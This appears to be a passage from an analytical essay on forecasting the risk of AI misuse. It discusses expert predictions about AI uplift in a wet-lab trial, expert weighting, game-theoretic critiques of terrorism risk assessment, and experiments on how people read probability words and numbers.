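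Anyone who stood by the conditional estimate should then have raised the baseline from 0.3% to about 1.5%. When the Institute put a similar question to another panel later in 2025, the median was still 0.3%, even though the definition now included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people. The panels had different members, so the comparison doesn't show that any particular person abandoned their conditional estimate. But it suggests that what experts say a result would mean can be a poor guide to what they think after seeing the result. They may have decided, after AI passed the test, that the test mattered less than they had supposed.

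### A forecast that a trial could check

The second panel also predicted the result of an experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Five of the 76 people who had only the internet completed the three core tasks, as did four of the 77 who also had the leading AI models of the time.

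Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, compare this with the forecasts of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

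The trial was large enough to expose these errors. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been 0.4%. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest from the result. But there were only 17 of them, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

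The experts underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test, and a later panel overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. No single correction, such as doubling every estimate, would have fixed both mistakes.

AI may still have helped participants in the trial. Those with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and an analysis Hong and colleagues did afterwards put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and contributed a researcher to the trial, cautions that such experiments could overstate or understate the effect outside the laboratory. For instance, about 40% of participants never uploaded an image for the AI to examine, and four new frontier models appeared during the trial.

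Before the result, the middle half of the panel's estimates for an outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. The range of answers also narrowed a good deal, but the panel had seen one another's forecasts, so conformity may explain part of the narrowing.

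No experiment of this kind can directly test the estimates of 0.2% or 0.3%. Rejecting a constant annual risk of 0.3% at the 95% level would take about a thousand years without an outbreak. The trial tested one belief behind the number, how much AI helps novices in a laboratory. It did not test the beliefs about how many people would try or whether what they made would spread.

### Weighting experts by their answers to other questions

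If some experts judge better than others, an analyst could give their estimates more weight. The best-known method is the mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model". Experts first answer seed questions, which ask for quantities that the analyst knows and they don't. For each quantity, they give a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that they think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle value, and a 5% chance that it is above the high value.

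The analyst then calculates two scores for each expert. The calibration score measures how well the expert's ranges match the true answers. For a well-calibrated expert answering 20 questions, about one answer should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher when the ranges are narrower. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, but usually gives no weight to anyone whose calibration is too low. The weights are then used to average the experts' answers to the question that matters.

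Suppose expert A scores 0.4 for calibration and 1 for information, while expert B, whose ranges are narrow but often miss, scores 0.001 and 2.5. The products of their scores are 0.4 and 0.0025, so A gets more than 99% of the weight.

Ten questions can expose gross overconfidence about quantities, whereas catching someone who wrongly says 1% takes about 300. If an expert's 90% ranges were sound, the chance of five or fewer out of ten containing the answer would be 0.16%.

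In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that used the method. They set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted average beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration and information. Rae and Alexander did not find evidence for elaborate processing, but this result provides some. It also suggests that track records help. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that for geopolitics but not for extinction.

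On the questions held back for testing, the weighted averages were less well calibrated than the simple ones, and they scored better because their ranges were narrower. That trade-off may suit an engineer who needs a usable figure for the strength of a dam. It is less suitable for estimating the risk of an unprecedented attack, because an overly narrow range is the error that critics fear most there.

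Seed questions also have to resemble the real question. An analyst of AI misuse could ask about last year's phishing losses or the results of unpublished laboratory trials, but has no known answers for seed questions about attempted biological attacks that used AI.

Parry and colleagues used something close to Cooke's procedure to pick out the 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial, judging them on 12 questions with known answers. Before the result, this group's median estimate for an outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. The middle half of the group's estimates still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. Even these forecasters would have disagreed about whether to buy a safeguard that was worth buying only if the risk exceeded 0.1%.

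## Whether deliberate attackers can be given probabilities

The laboratory trial could measure how much AI helps novices, but not how many people would attempt an attack. That number depends on people, who choose, learn and respond to defences, unlike the valves and pumps in a reactor. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of the 1975 reactor safety study. Lewis and colleagues criticised much of the study but called this omission "deliberate, and proper", because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence.

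They still discussed how hard sabotage would be and how much harm it could do. The analyses that Rasmussen's team relied on suggested that the thick-walled pipes, heavy shielding and emergency cooling that protect a plant against accidents would also hinder a saboteur. According to the same analyses, the worst sabotage should do no more harm than the worst accident. Lewis and colleagues added that a saboteur would find it much easier to force a shutdown and an expensive repair than to melt the core. An analyst can make all these judgments without knowing whether anyone will attempt sabotage.

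They are less reliable than they look, though, because a saboteur who knows how to disable one safeguard may disable the others too, so the failures can have a common cause.

### A probability for every decision

A 2004 presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security to assess biological threats every two years, and the department completed its first assessment in 2006. The department used probabilistic risk assessment and cited reactor studies that built on WASH-1400. It was therefore applying the method to terrorists, although Rasmussen's team had not applied it to saboteurs.

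The National Research Council reviewed the US Department of Homeland Security's biological threat risk assessment in 2008. One chapter of the review, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, reconstructs the assessment's event tree, which had 17 stages. The first three were how often a group would start an attack, which of eight kinds of target it would choose, and which of 28 biological agents it would use. At five stages somebody might detect or stop the attack, and the other 12 were up to the attackers. Specialists supplied probabilities for all 17, so the model treated a terrorist's choice of target as a chance event, like the failure of a pump.

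Suppose the specialists give a group a 30% chance of choosing a large building, a 20% chance of then choosing a particular agent, and a 50% chance of escaping detection. The branch has a probability of 3%. If such an attack would kill 1,000 people, the branch adds 30 expected deaths per attack. (These figures are invented.)

The real specialists gave a distribution for each probability instead of a single figure. For example, they might have said that the 30% could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. For each agent, the software drew values from these distributions, worked through the tree, and repeated the process 500 times. The trees that the department reported ranged from 1,184 to 192,928 scenarios. The department then scaled the results to add up to 1 and ranked the 28 agents by expected deaths.

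### What the review objected to

The National Research Council's committee thought that when an opponent is intelligent, the probability of each choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It wanted analysts to describe what terrorists want, know and can do, and to work out their choices from that. This matters most when the defender does something new. If the government stockpiled a vaccine against one agent, a sensible attacker would probably pick another. Analysts using a probability tree that fixed the first agent's share of attacks at 20% would miss this change, and would overstate the lives saved by the vaccine because they would include people whom the attackers would now kill by other means.

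The committee also found the tree needlessly complicated. Expected deaths depend only on the average of each distribution, so the committee advised the department to ask specialists for single probabilities rather than distributions. When the department asked whether newer methods, such as fuzzy logic, would handle large uncertainties better, the committee answered that probability theory was enough. Lohn, by contrast, wants experts to report their ignorance separately.

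The committee proposed removing two stages. One covered repeated attacks, and the committee wanted it removed because it believed that a first attack would change every assumption in the model. The other was the opening stage, on how often groups would attack, which the committee called a "distracting embellishment". Without that stage, the tree describes what would follow a group's decision to attack but does not forecast how often groups will make that decision.

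The scaling hid how large the risks were. If two agents account for 60% and 40% of the total, the expected deaths could be six and four a year, or 6,000 and 4,000. A health agency could use the percentages to decide which vaccine to buy first, but not whether either was worth buying. The committee suspected that the scaling was a well-meant attempt to soften stark numbers. It didn't think anyone could predict the true values precisely, but it wanted decision-makers to have some sense of their size.

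Its members all agreed that the assessment needed improvement, and they advised the government not to base decisions on it until the department had corrected the faults. In a chapter on *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, they called event trees insufficient on their own and proposed three models of intelligent attackers to use alongside them. In one of these models, the government invests in defences, the attacker observes them and picks the most damaging attack, and the government then responds with the defences it has bought.

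### What the department changed

Department of Homeland Security officials responded to a draft of the review in *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008). They said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already taken terrorists' aims and abilities into account, and that committee member Stephen Pollock had agreed in a meeting that this was possible. They admitted one mathematical error but said it had not affected the results. A simpler scoring exercise had also confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. This agreement is mildly reassuring at best, especially if both methods drew on the same specialists.

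The officials' best argument was against the proposed replacements, which assumed an attacker who always finds the most damaging plan. They thought this worst case unrealistic, because even the US government, with its advanced models, could not always predict what an attack would do. A realistic model would need data on what harm the terrorists *expected* to cause, and the officials said no such data existed.

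The changes they reported in 2008 were modest. They corrected the error and, with Pollock's help, improved the scaling, but the new results were still relative. They also budgeted for studies of other models, starting in 2009. In its public response, the Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable". Two years later, a National Academies committee reviewing risk analysis across the department "saw little evidence" that the department was aware of the full range of modern methods.

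### Two ports

The argument continued in the journal *Risk Analysis*, between people who had taken part in it from the start. Gerald Brown had served on the committee. Barry Ezell had polled experts for the department's rebuttal, and his co-authors on a 2010 article included the manager of the 2006 assessment. Ezell and colleagues defended a short formula:

*risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs × harm if it succeeds*

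They held that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from earthquakes or machine failures in this respect. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, do research.

In their main example, a terrorist group can attack port A or port B, but not both. Everybody knows that an attack would have a 30% chance of success at A and 60% at B. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The government can defend one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port. An analyst who expects the group to choose the port where it is more likely to succeed will predict an attack on B and recommend defending B heavily.

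Now suppose the group can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that it learns the attack would succeed, and it goes ahead. Otherwise it turns to A, where it has a 30% chance. The expected deaths are then:

*defend B heavily: 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000*

*defend both lightly: 0.6 × 200,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 200,000 = 144,000*

Brown and Cox's attackers care only about whether the attack succeeds, so they ignore the government's defences, which limit the deaths but don't stop the attack. In the last column of the table, the group instead wants to kill as many people as possible. It does no research, but it can see the defences.

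| Defence | Group always attacks B | Group first learns whether B would work | Group sees the defences and seeks the most deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 300,000 |
| Both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 120,000 |
| A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 600,000 |

Defending the top-ranked port is best if the prediction holds. In the last column, the group responds to that defence by moving to A, so the prediction fails and the expected deaths are five times what the analyst calculated. Defending both ports is never the worst option, and its expected toll never exceeds 144,000. Brown and Cox recommend this approach of limiting the largest expected loss across all the probabilities that the attacker's unknown information would allow. It closely resembles the robust decision-making that RAND's researchers applied to water supplies.

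Publishing an estimate of how likely an attack is can also change that likelihood. Brown and Cox imagine a group that reads the government's ranking of five possible attacks. It avoids the top two, which the government has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which seem too unlikely to work. It carries out the third, so the ranking turns out to be wrong. Another group, with no idea what would work, copies whatever is ranked first, which makes the ranking self-fulfilling. Keeping the ranking secret would prevent both effects, but outsiders could not then check it, and being open to such checks is one of the main arguments for using numbers.

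Even a correct estimate of the chance of an attack can be a poor guide to danger. If the group could research both ports, 28% of the time (0.7 × 0.4) it would find that neither attack would work, and would not attack. Brown and Cox call this the lowest risk for the defender, because it is the only case in which an attack is not certain. But the group would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 60% if it had attacked B without this research, so better information would lead it to attack less often but kill more people.

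### What analysts can know about attackers

The figure of 144,000 comes from multiplying probabilities. An analyst who added a branch for the group's research would have reached it with an ordinary event tree, and Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what attackers might learn. Their example is therefore evidence against event trees that omit the attackers' decisions, but much weaker evidence against using probabilities at all.

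In a letter to the journal, Ezell said that Brown and Cox had overlooked the "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that an analyst can't consider knowledge that only the terrorists have. Both points are partly right. To choose the better defence, the government in the example needs to know only that the group's research is possible, not what its results are. If the government doesn't know even that, the chance of an attack on port A could be 0%, 30% or 40%, and an analyst who reports one of these figures is guessing.

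Ezell also complained that toy examples don't show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula goes wrong in practice, or whether a game-theoretic model built with poor data would do better.

The evidence on prediction is also disputed. Brown and Cox cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock to claim that experts predict the actions of foreign leaders and fighters slightly worse than chance. The superforecasters' record on shorter-term questions suggests that this claim is too broad. Ezell pointed to a military system for predicting international crises, which was held to a standard of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of the system that found simple models could almost meet this standard, based largely on whether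 a conflict was already under way. But a model that relied only on this would miss every new outbreak. Similarly, an analyst who predicted every year that no unprecedented attack would occur would have been right so far, but would miss the first one.

### Working out the attacker's choice

Game theory offers a way to make the attacker's choice an output. Suppose a company can guard one of two computer systems each night, without the attacker knowing which. An attack on an unguarded system costs $1 million for the first and $3 million for the second, and a guard stops any attack. If the company always guarded the second system, an attacker who worked this out would always hit the first. Neither side can improve its position once the company guards the second system on 75% of nights and the attacker chooses the first 75% of the time:

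*attacker's expected gain from the first system = 0.75 × $1 million = $750,000*

*attacker's expected gain from the second system = 0.25 × $3 million = $750,000*

In the model, the second system is the less likely target because the company guards it more often. An expert who considered only the damage would probably have called it the more likely target.

The 75% depends on both sides knowing how much damage an attack would do and on the attacker wanting to do as much as possible. The department's officials had this weakness in mind when they criticised the committee's models. In the two-port example, if the group in the last column doesn't notice that the government has defended port B, it attacks B anyway, and the expected deaths fall from 300,000 to 60,000. A game-theoretic model therefore replaces a judgment about what attackers will do with several judgments about what they want and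 believe. Those may be easier to make, since groups publish their aims more often than their plans. *Outthinking the Terrorists* considers such models alongside experts' probabilities and computer searches of intelligence reports for signs of what groups are doing.

### Estimates that start from an attempt

An analyst can also leave out intent and estimate what would happen if someone attempted an attack. Lewis and colleagues did this qualitatively for sabotage, and insurers estimate the losses from the Atlanta bomb in dollars.

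In the invented hospital example, AI raised the success rate of attacks from 2% to 3%. At $5 million of damage per success, that raised the expected harm per attempt from $100,000 to $150,000. A security firm could check the increase in the success rate by testing attacks, with and without AI, on a copy of a hospital's network. The example also assumed that AI would double the number of attempts, which no test of the network could confirm because it depends on what criminals decide to do.

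The objection about intelligent attackers therefore applies most strongly to how many people try, how often they try, and which targets and methods they choose. Even there, it is weaker for common crimes. Burglars choose their targets, but insurers can still price burglary cover because thousands of these choices add up to a fairly steady rate. Phishing is similar, at least until a new defence or tool changes how criminals behave. The rate of engineered pandemics, however, might depend on the decisions of a few people.

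This objection mostly doesn't apply to the chance that a particular kind of attacker, using a given method, would get past defences that stay as they are. But "the probability of success if an attack occurs" is less specific, and it can depend heavily on the attacker's choices. Suppose the chance of getting into a network varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. A criminal who waits for a day when it is at least 50% will succeed 75% of the time on average. A more patient criminal who waits for at least 90% will succeed 95% of the time on average against the same network and defences.

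Records of past attacks can mislead for a related reason. Brown and Cox illustrate this using invented figures for a terrorist organisation that has elite and ordinary members.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite members | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary members | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All members | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

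Both groups succeed more often with type B attacks. Type A has the higher overall success rate only because the elite members usually choose it. A defender who has only the bottom row will conclude that type A attacks are four times as likely to succeed, and will strengthen the defences against those. If the new defences pushed everyone into type B attacks, and each group kept its success rate for that type, the overall share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%. The elite members' 91% rests on 11 attacks, so a real analyst should treat it with caution, but the ordinary members also do better with type B.

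Controlled trials largely avoid this problem. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory study, the researchers decided who could use AI, so more capable people choosing to use it could not explain a difference between the two groups. The participants were novices, however, and real attackers might be more skilled, more patient or better funded. An analyst would need a separate success rate for each kind of attacker and some idea of how many of each there are, which again depends on who decides to attack.

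Attackers can choose when and where to strike, which also makes the harm from a successful attack somewhat harder to estimate. A criminal group that locks a hospital's records during an influenza outbreak will do more damage than the average past attack.

An estimate that leaves out how likely an attempt is can still help with a decision. Suppose an attack that would cause $10 billion in damage has a 10% chance of success, and a safeguard on an AI model, at $50 million a year, would cut that to 5%. The safeguard saves an expected $500 million per attempt, so on cost alone it is worth buying if attempts come more often than once in ten years. But if half the attackers would switch to a rival's unprotected model, the saving to society falls to $250 million per attempt, and the break-even rate rises to one attempt every five years. The model's developer may be able to measure how much the safeguard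 reduces the success of attacks that use its own model, but it would have to guess how many attackers would switch.

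## What readers do with numbers, words and stories

Ministers and company directors who have to act on an estimate usually see only a number, a phrase or a story, and they rely on their own interpretation of it. Sceptics of numerical estimates say that numbers look more scientific than they are and make people overconfident, while defenders say that words and stories mislead people more. Researchers have tested parts of both claims on students, the public and national security officials.

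### How readers understand "very unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses seven fixed phrases to describe probabilities. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the phrases as the panel intends. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some slightly altered, and asked what probability the report's authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, others could also open the panel's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each phrase.

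| Phrase | What the panel means | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with a range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When readers saw only the words, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability, more than three times the panel's 10% upper limit for "very unlikely". Over half the readers still put "very unlikely" above 10% when the text included the numerical range. Being able to look up the definitions helped only slightly.

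The wording of the sentences may explain some of this, though it probably isn't the main explanation. Several sentences contained double negatives, such as one calling it unlikely that cyclones "will not become more intense", which a reader could easily take to mean the opposite. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same phrase.

Budescu later repeated the experiment with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported on the news site SciDev.Net that 27% of readers understood the phrases correctly when they appeared alone, and 40% did when numbers accompanied them. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that numbers helped most with the most extreme phrases, doubling the share of correct readings. Budescu told SciDev.Net that some readers may have let their own views about the climate influence their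 answers. An IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no need for a change because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection. The lack of serious objections is weak evidence that policymakers understood the phrases. Kent's colleagues didn't object to "serious possibility" either, and people who misread a phrase don't know that they have misread it.

Intelligence organisations have since adopted scales much like Kent's chart. Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?*, say that virtually all of them chose standard phrases after the intelligence failure that preceded the 2003 Iraq war. Professional experience reduces confusion about such phrases but doesn't remove it. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, asked people to translate "likely" and "unlikely" into a best estimate and a lowest and highest value. About a quarter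 of the experts, a small sample of 41 intelligence analysts, gave inconsistent answers, as did more than half of the non-experts.

In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) tested replacing verbal phrases with charts in which the darkness or thickness of a line showed how likely someone was to belong to an insurgent group. The 62 participants, Dutch analysts and officer cadets, judged probabilities about equally well from words and darkness, and less well from thickness, but they disagreed with one another a good deal with all three. Dhami and colleagues also cite evidence that analysts interpret phrases meant for chances below 10% as meaning much higher chances.

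Better-chosen phrases would help somewhat. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from evidence of how people interpret the phrases, and readers understood these scales better than the official ones. But readers must learn any such scale for it to work, and a minister may see reports from several agencies that define the same phrase differently.

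Putting estimates of AI misuse risk into words is likely to make the risk seem larger. The biology and biosecurity experts surveyed in 2025 put the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%. If an official summarised that as "very unlikely" and a minister read the phrase as the Illinois volunteers did, the minister would imagine a probability about a hundred times higher than the experts' estimate. The minister might know enough about epidemics to read it differently, but could not detect the error from the phrase alone.

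### Whether numbers make officials bolder

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested the sceptics' claim on 407 national security officials and 3,017 members of the public. Most of the officials were military officers at or near the rank of colonel. The public sample came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

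In one experiment, participants read about proposed missions, including a raid to free three hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound, and that soldiers who found them there were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% instead. All participants rated their support for the raid and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

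Among 199 officials at one military college, those who saw numbers supported the raid less and waiting more than those who saw words, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers create an illusion of rigour. Average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The other 208 officials judged three missions each, and numbers lowered their support by only 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Among the public, the fall was 0.45 points.

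Numbers also did not make good plans look better and bad plans look worse, another way they might have given analysts' judgments too much weight.

The result is less favourable to numbers than it looks, because the two versions may not have described the same raid. Friedman and colleagues cite a review of how people interpret such phrases, in which "likely" meant 69%, "very likely" 85% and "unlikely" 16%. The raid's planners thought it "unlikely" that they would harm civilians, which the numerical version gave as 35%. The chance of success is the chance that the hostages are there multiplied by the chance of rescuing them if they are:

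*with the numbers: 0.65 × 0.80 = 52% success, 35% chance of harming civilians*

*with the words, as people usually read them: 0.69 × 0.85 = 59% success, 16% chance of harming civilians*

On that reading, officials who saw words supported the raid more because it sounded safer and more likely to work. That would be another case of words misleading people, but it wouldn't show that numbers make anyone more careful. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the extra caution came from thinking harder about the risks or from a dislike of basing decisions on numbers.

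The experiment also differed from the way the public usually sees risk figures. Every participant read that the estimates were subjective and rested on incomplete information, whereas in the reactor study's executive summary the uncertainty appeared in small notes under the charts. The lowest figure in this version of the raid was 35%, so the experiment did not test whether "one in a million" reassures people too much, which is the question the reactor study raised.

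### Asking officials for numbers of their own

Sceptics find more support in the other experiment, in which participants made the estimates. Friedman and colleagues asked 208 of the officials and 1,561 members of the public 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Half answered with percentages and half chose from seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain".

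To compare numerical and verbal answers fairly, Friedman and colleagues sorted the percentages into the same seven categories as the words and gave every answer in a category the same value. Officials who used numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than officials who used words, and the gap for the public was 11%. People using numbers gave extreme answers more often. The officials' numerical answers averaged 26 percentage points from 50%, and their verbal answers averaged 19.

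The size of the gap depends on what people meant when they chose "remote". When Friedman and colleagues tried other translations of the phrases, the officials' gap shrank to between 6% and 8%. Most of the gap came from the weakest forecasters. Among people who scored better than the median, there was no significant difference between numbers and words.

So numbers can mislead the people who produce them, mainly those whose judgment was already poor. This matters for surveys of AI risk, which often ask for probabilities from specialists in biology or computing who may never have given one before. Training might help. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. But a trainer who can show people how often their confident answers about world affairs are wrong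 has no such record for estimates of the chance of an engineered pandemic.

### Rounding off 888,328 forecasts

If an analyst's exact percentages contain no information, rounding them should not make the forecasts less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. They divided the 0–100% scale into bands, moved each forecast to the middle of its band and recalculated the Brier scores. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average.

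| Forecasters | Seven bands, as in the current US intelligence scale | Three bands (low, medium, high) | Two bands (likely, unlikely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15% |
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236% | 562% |

The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original errors were so small. If one of them gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.02², or 0.0004. Rounding to three bands changes the forecast to about 17% and raises the score to 0.028, which is 70 times worse but still good.

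Both sides can cite these results. An analyst who replaces percentages with "low", "medium" and "high" loses a good deal of information, and a skilled analyst loses more. But with seven carefully defined phrases, most forecasters lose less than 1%. On a deliberately cautious test, the average superforecaster could make use of about 11 probability bands, each about nine percentage points wide, so the data offer little support for distinguishing 63% from 64%.

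However, the seven-band result probably understates how much information is lost by using words, because it assumes that readers know which band a phrase covers and take the middle of it. Budescu's volunteers did not interpret phrases this way, so a real reader would lose information twice, once when the analyst chose the phrase and again when the reader interpreted it.

For rare events, the results at the bottom of the scale matter most. Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts into seven equal bands and looked separately at the lowest band, from 0% to 14%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding these low forecasts improved the typical result by 0.5% on the Brier score and 7.5% on the log score, although it made the average Brier score 3.4% worse. For superforecasters, it made the typical result 32% worse on the Brier score and 55% worse on the log score. A superforecaster's "2%" therefore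 contained real information, but an ordinary forecaster's "2%" was often false precision, because a vaguer figure would have done at least as well.

The tournament asked about matters such as elections, economic growth and nuclear tests, not one-in-a-million events, and people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues had to replace every 0% forecast with 1% to avoid infinite penalties in the log scores. The results can't show whether anyone, including superforecasters, can tell a one-in-1,000 risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

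### How detail makes a story seem likelier

Each added detail makes a story less probable. The chance that a hospital loses its records because a clerk opened an email can't be higher than the chance that it loses them for any reason. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chance of one of two scenarios. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.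 Forecasters rated the longer story more than three times as likely, even though it required an extra event.

Critics of this research often argue that participants misunderstand the question. In Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. They may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. That explanation works less well for the Istanbul forecasters, because each group saw only one version and had nothing to contrast it with. But an experiment with separate groups doesn't show that a forecaster who saw both versions would still rank them incorrectly.

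Writers of AI scenarios need a believable chain of causes to show readers where a defender could step in, but that chain also makes the story seem likelier than it is. The Atlanta bomb scenario avoids this problem by instructing insurers to estimate their losses without judging how likely the attack is. A minister who reads a scenario about a chatbot, a disgruntled biologist and a stolen sample has no such instruction.

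Philip Tetlock found that imagining how events might unfold can lead experts to overestimate the probability of many outcomes at once. In a 2005 book on political judgment, he described exercises in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards they gave higher probabilities to so many incompatible outcomes that the totals came to well over 100%. The experts who were willing to consider several points of view, and who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their estimates most.

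Tetlock could detect this only because he had asked for numbers. If the experts had written that each future was "a real possibility", their statements would not have contradicted one another, and nobody would have noticed the problem. A facilitator can point out that the numbers add up to 150% and ask the experts to lower them. This correction is harder for AI misuse. If an expert lists ten ways of attacking a hospital, all ten could happen, so their probabilities don't have to add up to any particular total.

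Detail can make an outcome seem more likely even when numbers are included. People who saw a fuller fault tree for a car thought the car was more likely to fail, so a tree with many branches may affect readers much as a vivid story does. The added detail might improve their estimates if they had overlooked real dangers, but otherwise it might distort them. It is hard to know which without a record of actual failures.

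Asking for counts instead of percentages can make people's estimates more consistent. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. About 65% of the students gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible. When other students estimated how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only about 25% made this error. A question such as "of 100 hospitals that gangs attack this year, how many will lose their records?" may therefore draw fewer contradictory answers than a request for a probability. It is harder to phrase a question about an engineered pandemic this way, because there has never been one.

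### Ranges, ratings and reputations

Officials sometimes leave out a range because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. The psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, some with a numerical range and some with a statement in words that the figure was uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

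This is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish ranges, but statisticians had measured these figures, and the ranges were fairly narrow. Readers might well react differently to an agency that put the chance of an attack between 0.01% and 10%.

Readers also take in how wide a range is. Budescu's volunteers saw either the panel's own range beside each phrase or a narrower one inside it. For "very likely", those shown the narrower range gave ranges that were 11 percentage points wide on average, while those shown the panel's range gave ranges averaging 23 points. If an analyst's range is too narrow, as the reactor study's was, readers will probably be too confident as well. The sceptics' fear of false precision is justified here, but the problem is narrow ranges more than numbers as such.

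The evidence ratings that Aven and others want beside each probability may not work as intended. Irwin and Mandel found that analysts and non-experts both confused confidence with probability. When they read a term such as "low confidence", they moved their estimate up or down more than they widened the range around it. A director who reads "5% chance, low confidence" may conclude that the risk is below 5%, when the analyst meant that it could be far higher. A numerical range would be harder to misread this way. The analysts were about equally divided over whether they preferred words or numbers, though most thought numbers more informative.

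Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, compared how credible people find forecasters who use words and forecasters who use numbers. When forecasters had called an event improbable, people found those who had used numbers more credible if it happened, and those who had used words more credible if it didn't. For events that forecasters had called probable, the format made no difference.

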